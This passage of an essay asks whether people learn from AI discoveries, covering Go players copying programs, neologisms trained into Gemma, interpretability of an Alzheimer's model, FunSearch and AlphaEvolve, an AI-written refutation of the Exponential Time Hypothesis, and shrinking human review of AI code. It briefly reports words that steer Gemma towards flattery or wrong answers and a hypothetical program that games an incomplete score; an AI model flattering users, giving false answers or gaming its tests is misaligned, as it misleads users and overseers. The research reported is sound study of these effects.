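*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues) reports that professionals' moves improved sharply even when every move that matched the program's best choice was excluded. The professionals are therefore unlikely to have improved only by copying the programs, although memorisation could still have helped. A player who has learned a program's opening by heart reaches positions she has already studied, and may then play well without having understood anything more general. The paper leaves open whether novelty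 caused the better play, and how the programs led to either the novelty or the improvement.

Copying is common. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, published ten years after the Lee Sedol match, reports that professionals now train daily with the program KataGo and reproduce its moves. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choices more than 37% of the time. People in the Go world disagree about what this has done to creativity. A copied move can still be new, if "new" means that no professional has played it before.

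The Go records cover far more people than the chess study, but they come from ordinary play, not an experiment. Concept vectors may not be needed at all, since Go players could learn by studying programs' moves directly. A player at a computer can also try her own idea and see the program's reply, which the four grandmasters could not do. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this to future lessons. Their student networks did learn faster from selected prototypes than from random positions, but nobody has made the same comparison with people.

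### New words for machine concepts

If a machine's concept has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to discuss games. A word can combine with other words, and a good one is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A new word also guards against wishfully assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron", though it might not match what people mean by sentiment.

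One objection to coining words for machines' concepts is that those concepts will come to match ours as the machines improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems are more likely to widen the gap. Another objection is that existing words can describe anything, even if the description is long. They accept this, but say that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. I find the second objection stronger than they allow, because a new word saves effort only after people have learned it, and teaching it takes either the long description or a good set of examples.

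Their method adds an invented word to a language model, which stores every word as an embedding. The researchers use the new word in prompts and adjust only its embedding until the model gives the preferred kind of answer. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Most of their examples teach a human idea to the machine. Gemma, a small model, nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. When the request used an invented word for "varied", the guesses spread out and the chance rose steeply.

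In a contrasting example, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's answers scored an average of 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for ones that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. Asked for the opposite kind of answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. A user could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but would have learned the same thing by reading a few of the scored answers.

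In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words in English. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much it changed the answers. A score of 100% means the answers changed as much as in the training examples.

| What the word stood for | The new word | Gemma's description of it | Best single synonym |
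|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually had the intended effect on the model, but that doesn't make them informative to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a "machine-only synonym", because no English speaker would guess that meaning.

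The word for wrong answers has a similar problem. One of Gemma's descriptions mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, so a reader would expect broken text rather than fluent but false answers. The test measures whether a description controls the model. To find out whether a description teaches people anything, researchers would have to have people read it and predict the model's answers.

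### A medical clue from a network

Some researchers hope to learn about nature from networks trained on scientific data. In 2026 Goodfire reported on Pleiades, a Prima Mente network that can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire examined the network's internal workings and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. A simple model that Goodfire then trained on fragment length alone reached an AUC of 0.78. Goodfire also reports on its *Life Sciences* page that a readable classifier based on this finding worked on an independent group of patients.

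Biologists already had the concept of fragment length, so they didn't need a new word or set of puzzles. They learned from the network that fragment length might matter for Alzheimer's, which can be explained in one sentence.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) gives a sceptical account of this route to discovery. It describes a mixed record and argues that interpretability research explains the model, not the world. It attributes the difficulty to training, which does nothing to organise a network's knowledge in a form people could use. The Alzheimer's work partly answers the objection that interpretability explains only the model, because researchers can measure fragment lengths in new blood samples without using the network.

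They would still need to find out why the lengths differ. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the link could be real but misleading. Fragment length might reflect how a laboratory stored its samples, although the independent group makes that less likely. It might also reflect age, if the patients in both groups were older than the healthy people.

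## Do programs and proofs written by AI let people check and reuse its discoveries?

Goodfire had to study the inside of a network to learn that it relied on the lengths of DNA fragments. Some AI systems write out their discoveries as computer programs or mathematical proofs, which people can read directly. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence without writing out what it has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that such networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. A biologist who wants another structure has to run the network again. If she had a program that stated a general method, she could apply it to new cases and change any step she doubted.

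Recent AI discoveries written as programs or proofs have often had only one of three properties: being correct, being understandable to people, or being usable elsewhere.

### Reading a program to improve the next search

An early example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of grid points with no three in a line (a cap set). In two dimensions the grid has nine points, written as pairs of the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Three points are in a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and so do their second coordinates. The points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set, and any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (2, 2) is in line with (0, 0) and (1, 1). In eight dimensions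 the grid has 6,561 points, and in 2023 mathematicians knew the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

FunSearch works in a loop:

1. The researchers write a scorer and a skeleton program. The skeleton adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Only the function that sets the priorities is left for the system to write.
2. A language model sees two earlier versions of this function, the better one last, and writes a new version.
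3. A computer runs the skeleton with the new function and stores the function with its score, unless it fails or takes too long.
4. The next prompt draws mainly on high-scoring, short functions.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, after about a million samples from the language model. Only four of 140 runs succeeded.

A computer can confirm this result without anyone reading the program. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer can go through the set's 130,816 pairs and check that the third point is never in the set. The same check would work on a bare list of the 512 points, however the AI found them.

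The researchers learned more from the program than they could easily have learned from a list. Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. In *n* dimensions the largest set has roughly *C*ⁿ points, and the best earlier work had shown that *C* is at least 2.2180. One way to raise this lower bound is to find a better "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch wrote a program that built an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 coordinates each, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

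When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the recipe and found that rotating the entries within any group left it unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for recipes with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search could handle vectors of up to 24 coordinates, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The second search therefore gained 0.0018, compared with 0.0004 for the first. (The true value could still be as high as 2.756.)

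The idea for the second search came from the code, which is good evidence that reading the program helped. A computer could also have looked for symmetries in the list of vectors, but only if someone had thought to ask for that. The case was favourable because the readers were experts and the search preferred short programs, which can describe symmetric objects in a few lines.

FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. If an item of size 5 arrives and two bins have 6 and 10 units free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. FunSearch's rules tended to use the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, so they would probably choose the second. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum,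 and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. A warehouse manager could understand this strategy and try it elsewhere. But unlike the check on a cap set, these scores come from sample problems, so they don't guarantee good results on other kinds of item.

### Useful code that surprises its users

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, revises whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch revised a single function of 10 to 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood for 56 years.

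These programs do not necessarily explain the objects they find. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports using AlphaEvolve mainly to write search programs, whereas FunSearch's programs built the object directly. A search program might run for 1,000 seconds to improve on the best object so far, and a different search program might then start from the result. Someone who reads the code learns how the computer searched, but may not learn why the object is good. Novikov and colleagues suspect that building an object directly works best when it is highly symmetric, and that searching works better otherwise. If so, many discoveries will not provide the kind of insight that the FunSearch researchers gained.

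Engineers have still found readable code useful. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which Google DeepMind (2025) credits with recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind also says readable code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If the rule sends a job to the wrong machine, an engineer can trace the mistake to a particular line. If a neural network made the same mistake, she would have to retrain the network or work around the mistake.

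By 2026, companies were adopting some AlphaEvolve output that went against their engineers' intuitions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. In a customer statement published by Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna describes nearly 6,000 candidate programs and rewrites that no engineer would have tried. Both accounts are promotional, but they show that people who can test a design well enough will reuse it even if they would never have thought of it.

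When an automatic test is used to choose programs, it has to capture everything that matters. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts working with AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide the system towards valid solutions. Suppose a delivery company scores route planners only on distance. The winning program might save 50 km a day by reaching some shops after closing time. The score would not reveal this, but a person reading the code could notice that it never uses the opening hours. Readable code is therefore most valuable for checking when the automatic test is incomplete.

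### A proof that a computer checked

The automatic test can be much stricter for a mathematical proof. One example involves 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million billion for 50 variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

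In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, soon afterwards. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(*K* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where *K* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps for any choice of *c*.

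OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but judged it safe to assume that the hypothesis had been refuted. A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the file states the intended result correctly, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. People therefore had to read the theorem's statement, but could leave the rest of the checking to the computer.

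### From a correct proof to an understood one

Even a person who checks every step of a proof may not understand it. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours working through a difficult proof until he had checked all of it. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

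The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went through the same stages much faster. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was simpler but did not achieve the best possible bound. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. By then, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), by a blogger with a physics doctorate, had outlined the argument for readers outside the field.

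These follow-up proofs show that experts could learn enough from the AI's work to rebuild it in a better form. Most AI-written proofs may not be reworked this way, since this one overturned a famous hypothesis. In early October, OpenAI had released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once, and Fortnow describes complaints that they were badly written. He points out that early versions of human proofs are often no better, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. But few of those manuscripts are likely to attract several experts willing to rewrite them within days.

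Mathematicians can no longer assume that the author of a paper understands it. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes a statement by theoretical computer scientists on hiring in the age of AI. They want universities to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

### What people can do with the result

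The algorithm is impractical for real problems even if people understand the refutation. With base-2 logarithms and a generous *K* of 1, the fraction in the formula is 4/4 for 65,536 variables, so the algorithm has no advantage over trying every combination. The fraction falls to a half only at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the best version of the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the methods people already use in practice.

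However, theorists can reuse the result. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer support their conclusions, which may still be true. Bernardo Subercaseaux quickly observed that the new algorithm also gives a faster way to simulate a kind of idealised computer that can guess. Fortnow notes that the method brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

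Symbolic form helped people check and extend this result, but a discovery also has to reach people who were not looking for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* surveys machines that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions. One of the first, a robot called Adam, used logic to state competing hypotheses about yeast genes and chose experiments to distinguish between them. The survey calls for complete provenance, a full record of how each result arose. This lets other scientists retrace a discovery, but somebody still has to teach the discovery before it can meet Michie's ultra-strong standard.

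People do not necessarily learn from AI output just because they can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging than those who did not, and on average they were not significantly faster.

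### Who has time to read the code?

Volunteers will read the proof of a famous theorem, but everyday software is usually checked by colleagues who have other work to do. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests written by people with AI received no outside review or comment.

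*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. It reached the target ten months later, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
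|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with no human reviewer rose from about 11% to about 32%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

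Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". That goes too far for a proof in Lean, because a reader only needs to understand the theorem and trust the checker. The argument is more persuasive for ordinary software, which rarely comes with a complete statement of what it must do. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick out important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody could explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody could. Auditing a sample takes much less time than reviewing everything, but it leaves most of the code unread.

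At the company that He and colleagues studied, the loss of human review has not visibly lowered quality so far. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught many. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, and fewer people are now reading the code.
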